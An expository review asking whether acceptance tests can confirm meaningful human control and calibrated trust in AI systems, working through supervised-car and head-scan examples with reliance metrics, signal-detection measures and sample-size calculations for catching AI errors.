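# Can acceptance testing confirm calibrated trust and meaningful human control of AI systems?

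## Conceptual and formal analysis of human control

Meaningful human control is control in which a system responds to the relevant human reasons and an able, informed person can answer for what it does. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars took up the principle, but it was much less clear what designers, or anyone running an acceptance test (a test whose result decides whether a system goes into use), had to do to meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

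They point to cases in which a human is present but lacks control. A person who only presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is "in the loop", but has too little information and too few options to control anything. Another person may have real influence over the system but be psychologically unable to respond under the circumstances, or badly mistaken about what the system can do.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe a supervised automated car as an everyday system with this problem. The car keeps its lane, detects and reacts to objects, and normally completes a trip without help, and its manufacturer advertises these abilities. Its machine-learning components, trained on data from public roads, recognise objects and predict behaviour. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must stay alert and take over when alerted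 by a message and a loud sound. The car does not monitor whether the driver is alert.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the theory of guidance control by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who stays indoors while someone in the street needs help does not meet the first requirement, because he recognises the reason to go out but does not act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and apply both requirements to it.

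Responsiveness becomes the *tracking* condition: the system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. "Reasons" is a wide word here. It covers goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, as Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes. To make "respond" precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be a fact that matters, say that a child is on the road. The system tracks P when two conditionals hold:

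- if P were true, the system would register P;
- if P were false, the system would not register P.

Both are claims about situations that may never have occurred, which makes tracking hard to test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorted new pictures without error. It was detecting snow, because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Its perfect record was therefore no evidence that it tracked wolves, since the test did not separate the animal from the background. Similarly, a car's perfect record with pedestrians in a trial is no evidence that it tracks pedestrians if all of them were on marked crossings.

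To be under meaningful human control, a system must track both the facts and the reasons that people draw from them, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons did. For an automated car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road among these reasons, but possibly not a driver's private interpretation of them. They also allow engineers to achieve tracking by changing the road instead of the car. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Tracking is therefore a property of the interaction between people, system and setting. A system can also track reasons that are wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses an unlawful weapon for an unlawful attack.

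Ownership becomes the *tracing* condition. In the philosophical literature, tracing explains why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash that he could no longer have avoided at the moment it happened: his responsibility leads back to the decision to drink. For an autonomous system, the condition is that at least one person involved in its design or use

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
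- understands that others may justly hold that person to account for those effects.

The same person must satisfy both clauses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Everyone means well and each clause is true of somebody, but no one satisfies the condition. The same can easily happen with the supervised car. Its engineers may know that the object recognition fails in low sun but consider the driver responsible, while the driver accepts responsibility but believes the advertising that the car drives itself.

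Appointing someone to take the blame does not close such a gap. Discussing the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg, Kozlovski points out that naming the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible would not have achieved tracing. That person would also need training for the role and a system that makes it technically feasible to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that, to satisfy the tracing condition, designers need social and psychological data on whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part in practice, a requirement that matters a good deal for testing.

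### Four properties and a framework

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract for an engineer to implement or an assessor to check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who included engineers, philosophers and designers, tried to make them more concrete. They took the two conditions as given, collected ideas for how a system might meet them, and grouped the ideas into four properties. These properties are reasoned proposals, not experimental findings.

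1. *An explicit moral domain.* Car makers already specify an operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which they designed the automation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which the system ought or ought not to operate, given reasons such as safety, travel time and the independence of older people. The system must keep within both limits.
2. *Compatible representations.* Driver and car each need a workable picture of the task, of the other's abilities and of who is doing what.
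3. *Ability and authority.* The people concerned must be able and entitled to act on their responsibility.
4. *Explicit links.* Whoever makes a morally weighty decision about the system should know at the time that it is theirs (the forward link), and for any outcome an investigator should be able to find the human decisions behind it (the backward link).

Ability and authority come with an ordering, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from work by Frank Flemisch and others on human-machine systems:

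ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should be responsible only for what they have authority over, and have authority only over what they are able to do. Supervised driving can break this rule. The driver of a supervised car is always responsible and has full authority, because the steering wheel and pedals always work. But a last-second warning, a wandering mind or skills faded from disuse can each reduce the driver's ability below what that responsibility and authority require, and the design documents won't show whether this has happened.

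Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that requiring explicit links is more demanding than the original tracing condition. They ask for logs of all relevant decisions in design, policy and use, so that an outsider can inspect the tracing. In their view, a system must have all four properties to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee it. How much of each property is needed depends on the context. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* likewise treats tracking as a matter of degree.

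Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, works at a larger scale. He compared how people in defence, automated driving and healthcare had used the concept, added neighbouring ideas such as certification and contestable AI, and distilled nine principles. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The others concern

- the difference between near (*proximal*) and remote (*distal*) control,
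- a view of the whole system with its subsystems,
- evaluation as well as design,
- updating,
- the involvement of many stakeholders,
- joint control by human and machine, and
- redundancy, which Calvert notes was not part of the theory before.

His framework places everyone who can influence the technology on three levels. The nearest level contains the technology itself, its user and perhaps a remote supervisor. The next contains designers and manufacturers, user training and the surroundings in which the system operates. The furthest contains government, regulators and society. An assessor can go through the levels and ask what control each party has and how it exercises that control.

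The principle of updating complicates any one-time test. Calvert distinguishes deliberate changes, such as a software update or a training course, from changes that come with experience, as the driver gets used to the car or the car's software learns. He mainly presents experience as improving control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention the opposite case, drivers who speed because steering assistance makes them comfortable. Either way, the driver and car will differ slightly six months later from when an assessor examined them.

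The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential to meaningful human control, though tracing (in 17 records) and tracking (in 12) came up often. Certifying "meaningful human control" therefore establishes very little unless the assessor names the definition used.

### Conditions for the person on watch

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when the person assigned to watch a system can reduce its risks. This question is narrower and closer to what a buyer wants to know. They propose four conditions and use them to examine, among other things, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

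*Causal power* means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing is only a pseudo-option. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it. *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues describe a case close to that of the supervised car, in which a person oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles but the job is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests.

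Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition on which a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They count an overseer as effective if the overseer is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions. The requirement of fitting intentions excludes a case that tracing alone would allow. An overseer of university admissions who deliberately overrides good scores for applicants of colour understands the system and can be held to account for what he does with it, but he is useless as a safeguard.

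Like the four properties, these conditions contain words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is intentional, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different amounts of each. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead assess the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is probably the better definition for judging a system in service. Before deployment, however, there is hardly any harm to count, so an acceptance test has to rely on conditions like those Sterz and colleagues list.

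### What inspection, trials and the organisation can settle

Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder each condition, and group them under technical design, the individual person and the environment. Gaube and colleagues similarly divide factors into technical, human and organisational ones. These groups are a rough guide to what evidence an assessor can get. An assessor can inspect a design, but needs trials to learn what people do with it. Whoever deploys the system controls the working conditions, as a delivery company would if it bought a fleet of the supervised cars.

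| Condition | Inspection can check | Trials with people must show | The company determines in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power, authority | Wheel, pedals and button override the automation in every mode | Drivers manage a takeover in the time the warning leaves them | Schedules and routes that leave that time or take it away |
| Epistemic access, compatible representations | Each mode has its own signal; the manual is correct | Drivers know who is steering and notice errors that trigger no warning | Training and refresher courses |
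| Self-control | Whether the car monitors attention (this one does not) | Attention lasts through long uneventful drives | Length of shifts, fatigue |
| Fitting intentions | Almost nothing | Little, since drivers know that someone is watching | Bonuses, workload, paperwork after a takeover |
| Tracking, moral domain | A written domain; technical limits such as geofencing | Car and driver respond properly when the relevant facts vary | The roads on which the cars actually run |
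| Tracing, explicit links | Decision logs; a list of answerable people | Those people understand the car and accept their part | Whether the posts stay filled and the logs complete |

Hardly any condition fits into one column. Inspection is most useful for assessing causal power, but even there it shows only that the means of intervention exist. Time pressure can still remove that power, for example when an override is available for a split second but the driver needs several seconds to use it. Assessing epistemic access depends most on trials, because the assessor can read the manual but only drivers can show what they have understood from it. Among the factors Sterz and colleagues list, training affects all four of their conditions, while exhaustion harms all except causal power.

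The last column is the hardest to test because its contents do not exist yet when the test takes place. If drivers have to file a report each time they override the car, some may let a doubtful manoeuvre pass to avoid explaining themselves. Sterz and colleagues warn of this effect. A driver whose pay depends on punctuality has a role conflict. The company can promise suitable shifts and pay before it takes delivery, and an assessor can record the promise, but can check whether the company keeps it only in the months that follow. The same problem arises in medicine. In an example by Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans, and one component of oversight is the working time that the hospital sets aside for reviewing the tool's output.

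### Formal verification of the interaction

Some items in the inspection column can be checked by proof, which is stronger than inspection. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a dangerous state in which the driver believes that the car has control while the car has left it to the driver. Whether a design permits such a state depends on the logic of its modes and signals, so it can be settled by proof. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann (2002) developed a method for this in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* and applied it to an autopilot on a commercial aircraft. Matthew Bolton, Ellen Bass and Radu Siminiceanu (2013) reviewed the wider field in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*.

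The analyst describes the machine as a set of states with the events that lead from one to another, does the same for the user's understanding of the machine or for the user's task, and adds what the interface shows in each state. A program then explores every combination that can be reached from the start and looks for violations of stated rules. A much simplified supervised car has five modes:

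| Mode | Who steers | Lamp | Effect of turning the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Driver | Off | Driver keeps control |
| Automated | Car | Green | Manual |
| Request (leaving its domain) | Car, with alarm | Red | Manual |
| Suspended (camera blinded) | Nobody | Green | Manual |
| Swerve (emergency manoeuvre) | Car | Green | None |

Pressing a button takes the car from Manual to Automated. The end of the domain, the loss of the camera and an obstacle each take it from Automated to a different one of the remaining modes. When the camera recovers or the manoeuvre ends, the car returns to Automated. The lamp stays green in Suspended because the designer wired it to show that the function is switched on. The driver's manual contains two rules: when the lamp is green the car is steering, and turning the wheel always gives you control.

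The search starts in Manual, reaches all five modes within two steps, and finds a counterexample to each rule. After "button, camera lost", the lamp is green and nobody is steering. After "button, obstacle", the driver turns the wheel and nothing happens. The designer then gives Suspended the red lamp and the alarm, and lets the driver interrupt a swerve by turning the wheel. A second search finds no violation in any of the five modes. No sequence of events leads to any other mode, so both rules hold for every possible trip, however long, which no number of test drives could establish.

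The search shows where the driver is powerless, but someone still has to judge whether the locked wheel is acceptable or a defect. Flight envelope protection in aircraft also restricts the operator, by blocking pilot commands that would take the plane outside its safe limits, yet Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite it as a good way to keep a system within its domain.

The two rules also cover only the car and its signals, whereas a buyer also wants to know that the car will not keep moving with nobody steering. To prove this, the analyst has to add the driver's behaviour to the model, for instance as the rule "when the lamp turns red, the driver turns the wheel". With this rule, Suspended is always followed by Manual, or by Automated if the camera recovers first, and the proof succeeds. If the analyst then adds a state for a driver whose mind has wandered during a long stretch of green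 and who does not react, the search immediately returns the sequence "button, lapse of attention, camera lost". The car has no sensor that could distinguish this driver from an attentive one. The whole proof therefore depends on an assumption about the driver for which it contains no evidence. The model also leaves out how long anything takes, so a driver who reacts after ten seconds satisfies the rule as well as one who reacts after one.

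The model also implicitly assumes that the car can detect its own failures. It has an event for a lost camera because the car can detect that loss, but none for a working camera whose picture the software misreads. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fatal 2016 crash in which a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. In the model, such a car is in Automated with a green lamp, and every proven rule holds until the collision. Formal verification of the interaction can therefore support claims about authority and correct signals, but very few about tracking when a learned component handles perception.

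Formal verification is also limited by the size of the system. Twenty components with two states each allow 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu note that formal verification scales less well than simulation. Analysts usually respond by leaving details out of the model, and each omission adds an assumption that someone has to check.

### Is tracing something one can measure?

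One may object that tracing is less suitable as a test criterion than this suggests, because whether a person can justly be held responsible for a machine's conduct is a moral question. An assessor can measure reaction times and count correct answers about the manual, but she cannot measure deserved blame, and a high score on the things she can measure might only make a moral judgement look like an engineering result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven grant part of this premise. They note that people who accept their definition of tracking may still disagree on whether a given system satisfies it, because they disagree about which norms apply.

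Kozlovski adds that reasons, once weighed, may not single out one best action, a difficulty that better instruments would not remove. A car behind a slow cyclist can overtake with a modest margin or stay behind and hold up traffic, and there may be no fact about which is right. A scenario test, in which people and system work through situations chosen in advance, would then have no correct response to score against in that situation. Kozlovski argues that the problem also affects tracing, because reasons play a part in attributing responsibility. A person who has to justify the choice can cite good reasons for it, but someone else could have cited equally good reasons for the alternative.

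The objection is sound against using a number to confirm tracing, but much weaker against using numbers to refute it. The definition has factual preconditions that an assessor can examine, such as understanding what the system can do. If drivers cannot say in which conditions the car hands back control, they do not understand its capabilities in the way the definition requires, whichever theory of blame is correct. Calvert reports an earlier model that he and colleagues devised for automated driving, which estimates how far each person involved with the system can exert meaningful control and produces a score. Numerical measures of reliance, which record when people follow or override a system, can also serve as proxies.

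Proxies used in this way have to match the form of the definition. Tracing needs only one suitable person, so the drivers' ignorance alone does not disprove it; an engineer or a fleet manager might qualify. The assessor has to show that everyone on the list lacks at least one of the two kinds of understanding. That is feasible when the explicit links exist and the list is short. If nobody can produce a list, the system fails on the fourth property instead. It is easier to show that a system fails the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, because they concern a particular person on watch. If this driver cannot take over in time, oversight by this driver is not effective, and an expert at headquarters cannot make up for that.

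An average over the conditions would be a poor proxy for the same reason. Excellent logs could offset a driver's lack of time to act, although Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that the complete absence of one property is enough to rule out control. A separate minimum for each condition avoids this problem but again raises the question of how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues expressly leave that question open, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues refer it to a qualitative study of each setting. Someone therefore has to choose and defend the minimum for, say, a takeover on a motorway, and that choice involves the moral judgement at issue in the objection.

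## Measuring calibrated trust, and how many trials a test needs

An assessor needs a measurement to compare with the chosen minimum. For the person on watch, the obvious measure is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness (how well it does what its user needs) and changes with it across situations. Researchers either ask people about their trust or watch what they do, but people's answers often differ from their behaviour. Another difficulty is that a test can show whether people catch the AI's errors only when the AI makes some, and a system good enough to buy makes few errors.

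### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Much of this research takes its terms from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, whether that is following, checking or overriding the system. An operator may trust the automation but not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people sometimes also have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

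Lee and See describe the match between a person's trust and a system's capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. *Calibration* is how closely trust corresponds to capability. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts the system's separate functions and modes to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability instead of the long-run average.

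Suppose the supervised car handles 98% of situations correctly in dry weather and 80% in heavy rain, and a trial contains equal numbers of each. A driver who expects 89% in all weather looks perfectly calibrated on average but overtrusts the car in rain, undertrusts it on dry roads and has no resolution. A trial held only in dry weather would not reveal that the driver's trust stays the same in rain. An assessor therefore has to vary the system's trustworthiness within the test and check whether the user's trust changes with it.

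### Asking people and watching them

The cheapest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire, which military trials also use to ask soldiers about new equipment. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, count over 60 surveys of trust in automation, robots and computers, and report that their proven reliability, validity and usability vary widely. Some surveys give a single score for whether a person trusts the system, while others divide trust into factors that can help explain why. Short surveys suit repeated use during a task. Long ones give more data but tire people, which lowers the quality of their answers.

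*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) lists the common trust questionnaires with their known strengths and weaknesses. One has twelve items, such as "The system is deceptive", and gives consistent scores, but later work found its internal structure weak. Another, for robots, has forty items that ask for percentages, such as how much of the time the robot will be responsible. People answer it consistently, but its validity is poor, so it is doubtful that their answers measure trust.

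Even a good survey measures only what people are aware of. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. A buyer who had used the scale to screen out complacent operators would have rejected those who were better at detecting failures.

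More recent data show a loose link between reported reliance and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Reported reliance correlated even less with use of the AI's explanations (0.26), and it was lower among people who made more use of the underlying evidence. A buyer who picks the design with the highest trust score may therefore pick the one whose users check the evidence least.

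Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioural and physiological measures. Liebherr and colleagues place questionnaires before and after use, so that they don't interrupt it, and behavioural measures, such as response time or agreement with the system, during use.

They also describe three ways to judge calibration from such data. The most common is to compare groups that use systems of different quality and see whether people trust the better system more, but they can do so even when both groups trust too much. The second is to correlate changes in trust with changes in trustworthiness. This tests resolution, but trust can follow every change and still be too high throughout. The third is to measure how far people depart from ideal behaviour, which gives an absolute standard if the assessor knows what the right behaviour was.

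### Tracking trust during use

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to measure trust and trustworthiness on one scale and compare them continuously. They built a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance and law and gave it to 15 participants, five per field. At each step, a participant sent a request, accepted or rejected the answer, and gave four ratings, including how reliable and how predictable the system seemed. The program combined the decision and the ratings into a trust estimate between 0 and 1, with the decision weighted at about 85%.

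Without the participants' knowledge, an observer planted flaws in some answers and corrected others. The observer also graded each of these events, and the program used the grades to estimate trustworthiness. When the two estimates differed by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the field, the screen showed a warning.

The difference exceeded the threshold in 103 of 144 steps. The trust estimate did not change after 16 of the 25 planted flaws, and this happened with both experts and novices. People may have missed the flaws, or noticed them and not cared, or the estimate may have been too coarse to register a change of mind. The logs are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Warnings had little effect on their own. In 21 of the 26 over-trust steps with only a warning, the trust estimate stayed the same.

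All 15 sessions began in "under-trust", although the participants' intention to trust the chatbot was fairly high, averaging 5.0 on a seven-point scale. The designers had set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness to 0.925, the language model's score on a general benchmark, while the participants' initial trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 0.658. If the designers had set initial trustworthiness to 0.66, the average participant would have been almost perfectly calibrated at the start.

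The timing created a similar artefact because the program lowered the trustworthiness estimate before the participant saw the flawed answer, but updated the trust estimate only afterwards. Even an alert participant could therefore appear to overtrust the system for one step.

Ding and colleagues present these results as findings about their instrument, not its users, which is all that a study with 15 people and an observer who chose when to intervene could justify. But the difficulty with the starting value applies to any calibration score that subtracts one number from another, because neither number has meaning outside the procedure that produced it. One remedy they suggest is using tasks in which participants choose among options of independently known quality. Most experiments on reliance already have such a standard, since the experimenter knows which advice is correct.

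### Reliance on right and wrong advice

The simplest tests measure how much people follow the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two such measures. The switch fraction is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right. A test of appropriate reliance has to measure both over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

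Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter pair of measures in 2023. The person answers first, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ count, because agreement leaves open whether the person relied on the AI at all. As *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the formulas,

- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer;
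- relative self-reliance (RSR) = of the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

Imagine a doctor who decides whether each of 100 head scans shows bleeding, and an AI tool that does the same:

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 12 |
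| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

RAIR is 12/15, or 80%, and RSR is 6/10, or 60%. The doctor alone would score 80% and the AI alone 85%, and together they score 88%. An operator who always adopts the AI's answer would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, which makes the lack of oversight obvious.

The bottom row shows a weakness of RSR for anyone who wants to certify oversight. In five cases the doctor and the AI made the same mistake, and RSR leaves these out. RSR is therefore 60%, although the doctor stopped only 6 of the AI's 15 errors, or 40%. Shared mistakes matter a good deal in practice because a human check adds nothing there. A buyer should therefore ask for the share of all AI errors that people catch, alongside RSR.

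The other weakness is the procedure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for a first answer before showing them the advice. A hospital may work this way, but the driver of a supervised car never submits a steering decision for comparison. If users see the AI's output first in real use, a test that makes them answer before seeing it measures performance on a different task, and perhaps an easier one, because they have already thought about the case. Raees and Papangelis also report that 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants, seven simulated the AI, and few tracked how reliance developed over time.

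### Two operators, four error rates

Where people only accept or override outputs, the assessor can measure how often they override wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones. Suppose the tool has marked 100 scans as clear, but 10 of them show bleeding. The error prevalence, the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, is 10%. Operator A accepts everything. Operator B overrides 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs, and each override changes the result from clear to bleeding.

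A gets the 90 correct scans right and the 10 wrong ones wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. B rescues 8 of the 10 errors but spoils 9 of the 90 correct results, for 8 + 81 = 89%. On accuracy, the operator who never looks at a scan wins. With *p* for the error prevalence, the general formulas are

A's accuracy = 1 − *p*

B's accuracy = 0.8*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.1*p*

and the two are equal at *p* = 1/9, or 11.1%.

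| Error prevalence | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Harm ratio at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 87% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 90% | 89% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 99% | 89.9% | 12.4 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 125 |

Neither operator changes from row to row. The number of errors put into the test determines which operator looks better, so an assessor could favour either one without lying. A's score is the AI's own accuracy and would be the same without A. Yet accuracy of the final decision is a common measure in this research, used in 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined.

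### Sensitivity and willingness to override

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. One is the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and the other is the general readiness to override. Let *H* be the share of AI errors that the operator overrides and *F* the share of correct outputs that the operator overrides. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(80%) = 0.84. Then

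sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

For B, *d′* = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and *c* = 0.22. A *d′* of zero means that the operator overrides right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive *c* means that the operator leans towards accepting outputs. An operator C who overrides 90% of errors and 20% of correct outputs has the same *d′* as B, but a *c* of −0.22. C is no better than B at recognising errors, but is more willing to intervene. Training in how to read scans might raise *d′*, while an instruction to be more careful would mostly lower *c*.

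The distinction helps in interpreting experiments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data. Adding plain-language explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the overall pattern looks more like a shift in *c* than a gain in *d′*. The explanations made participants follow the AI somewhat more, and this effect did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

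Both numbers need to be used with care. The formulas assume that the operator's impressions of right and wrong outputs follow normal curves of equal width. They fail for A, whose *H* and *F* are both 0, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. A common repair adds half a case to each count of overrides and one to each total. With 10 errors and 90 correct outputs, this gives A a respectable-looking *d′* of about 0.85, although A never looked at the outputs. The score comes entirely from the unequal numbers of errors and correct outputs. An assessor should report *H* and *F* alongside anything computed from them.

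### Weighting errors by harm

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In the example, accepting a wrong output sends home a patient with a brain bleed, while overriding a correct one leads to a needless second examination. Suppose the first mistake does *w* times as much harm as the second. At 10% errors, A causes 10*w* units of harm and B causes 2*w* + 9. If *w* is 10, A causes 100 units and B causes 29, so B does less harm even though A is more accurate. C causes slightly less harm than B, at 28 units, although its accuracy is only 81%.

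The last column of the table gives the value of *w* at which A and B cause equal harm. At an error prevalence of 1%, B is the better choice only if a missed bleed is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless examination. At 0.1%, it must be more than 125 times as bad. If *w* is 10, B's vigilance is worthwhile only when the error prevalence exceeds 1.2%. Below that, the needless examinations outweigh the few bleeds that B finds.

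For an operator of given sensitivity, one can even calculate the criterion that keeps total harm lowest:

best *c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / (*w p*)] / *d′*

With *w* = 1 the formula maximises accuracy. Someone with B's sensitivity, facing 10% errors, would be most accurate, at 93.5%, by overriding only about half of the errors and 2% of the correct outputs. An acceptance test that rewards accuracy would therefore push a capable operator towards letting half of the bleeds through.

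The ratio *w* is a judgement about patients and resources that statistics cannot supply. If the buyer sets it before the test, at least nobody can choose it afterwards to suit the result. The tie point is still useful when people cannot agree on one value, because they may disagree on whether a missed bleed is 50 or 500 times as bad as a second scan but agree that it is more than 12 times as bad.

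### How many errors does a test need?

Suppose that a buyer requires operators to miss fewer than 5% of the AI's errors. If the true miss rate is *m* and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of catching all of *n* errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *m* is below 5%, the test must be so long that an operator with a miss rate of 5% would get through without a miss at most one time in twenty:

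0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 AI errors, all of them caught. To show a miss rate below 1%, it needs 299, again all caught. In general, catching all *n* errors supports an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the miss rate.

This is the smallest test that can support the claim, but good operators will often fail it. Someone who misses only 1% of errors, well within the requirement, has just a 55% chance of catching all 59. If the buyer wants to allow one miss and still support the 5% bound, the test needs 93 errors. It also needs correct outputs, which are at least easy to obtain, because an operator who overrides everything would catch all 59 errors.

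The more reliable the AI, the longer it takes to test whether operators are monitoring it properly, because there are fewer errors for them to catch. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, collecting 59 errors takes about 590 cases. If it errs in one case in 1,000, collecting them takes about 59,000 cases, which would take an operator who reviews 100 cases per working day more than two years.

### Errors that share an operator

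The calculation assumed independent errors, but no buyer tests 59 operators on one error each. Suppose that ten operators face six errors each, 60 in all, and catch every one. An attentive person tends to catch all six and an inattentive one to miss several, so the results for one person resemble one another. Statisticians describe the resemblance by a correlation *ρ* within operators. With *k* errors per operator, the effective number of independent errors is

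*n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

If *ρ* is 0.3, the 60 errors count as 60/2.5 = 24 independent errors. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%, compared with 5% for 60 independent errors.

Giving each operator more errors helps only up to a limit. As *k* grows, the effective number of errors for ten operators approaches 10/0.3, or about 33, so ten operators cannot support a bound below roughly 8.6%, however many errors each one sees. To reach 59 effective errors with six per operator, the buyer needs 25 operators and 150 errors. At one error per 1,000 cases, that requires about 150,000 cases.

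The value of 0.3 has to come from earlier trials or a cautious assumption, because a test without misses contains no information about how misses cluster. The formula is also only an approximation when the results are this one-sided. Errors can also cluster by kind. If all ten operators see the same six faulty scans, the test covers six AI errors, not 60, and if all six are obvious bleeds, the results are little evidence of how operators would handle subtle ones.

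### Planting errors

The assessor can shorten the test by planting errors. If planted errors bring the share of faulty outputs up to 10%, the test needs 590 cases instead of 59,000, and the assessor can choose subtle errors as well as obvious ones. But planting errors also changes the system that people are learning to trust. An operator with calibrated trust should trust a tool that errs in one case out of ten much less than one that errs in one out of a thousand. The vigilance that the assessor records may therefore be appropriate for the test version of the tool, and may appropriately disappear after the operator has worked with the real one for a while.

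The formula for the best criterion shows how large the effect could be. An operator with B's sensitivity who considers a missed bleed ten times as bad as a needless examination, and acts accordingly, should catch about 87% of errors when 10% of cases contain one. With the same skill and values, that operator should catch only about 13% when one case in 1,000 contains an error. Real people do not compute criteria, and controlled experiments would have to show whether they shift in this direction when errors become rare. If they do, the test result could mislead even if no operator becomes bored or careless.

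Planting many errors could also distort the results. Razin and Alexander, drawing on Lee and See, report that users do not form trust if a system performs below a threshold between 70% and 85%, depending on the task. A test with 30% errors could fall below that threshold and would then measure how people treat a tool they never trusted. Trust also does not simply return when the planted errors stop. Liebherr and colleagues cite studies in which people reacted more strongly to a decline in reliability than to an equal improvement, so early errors could affect the rest of the session.

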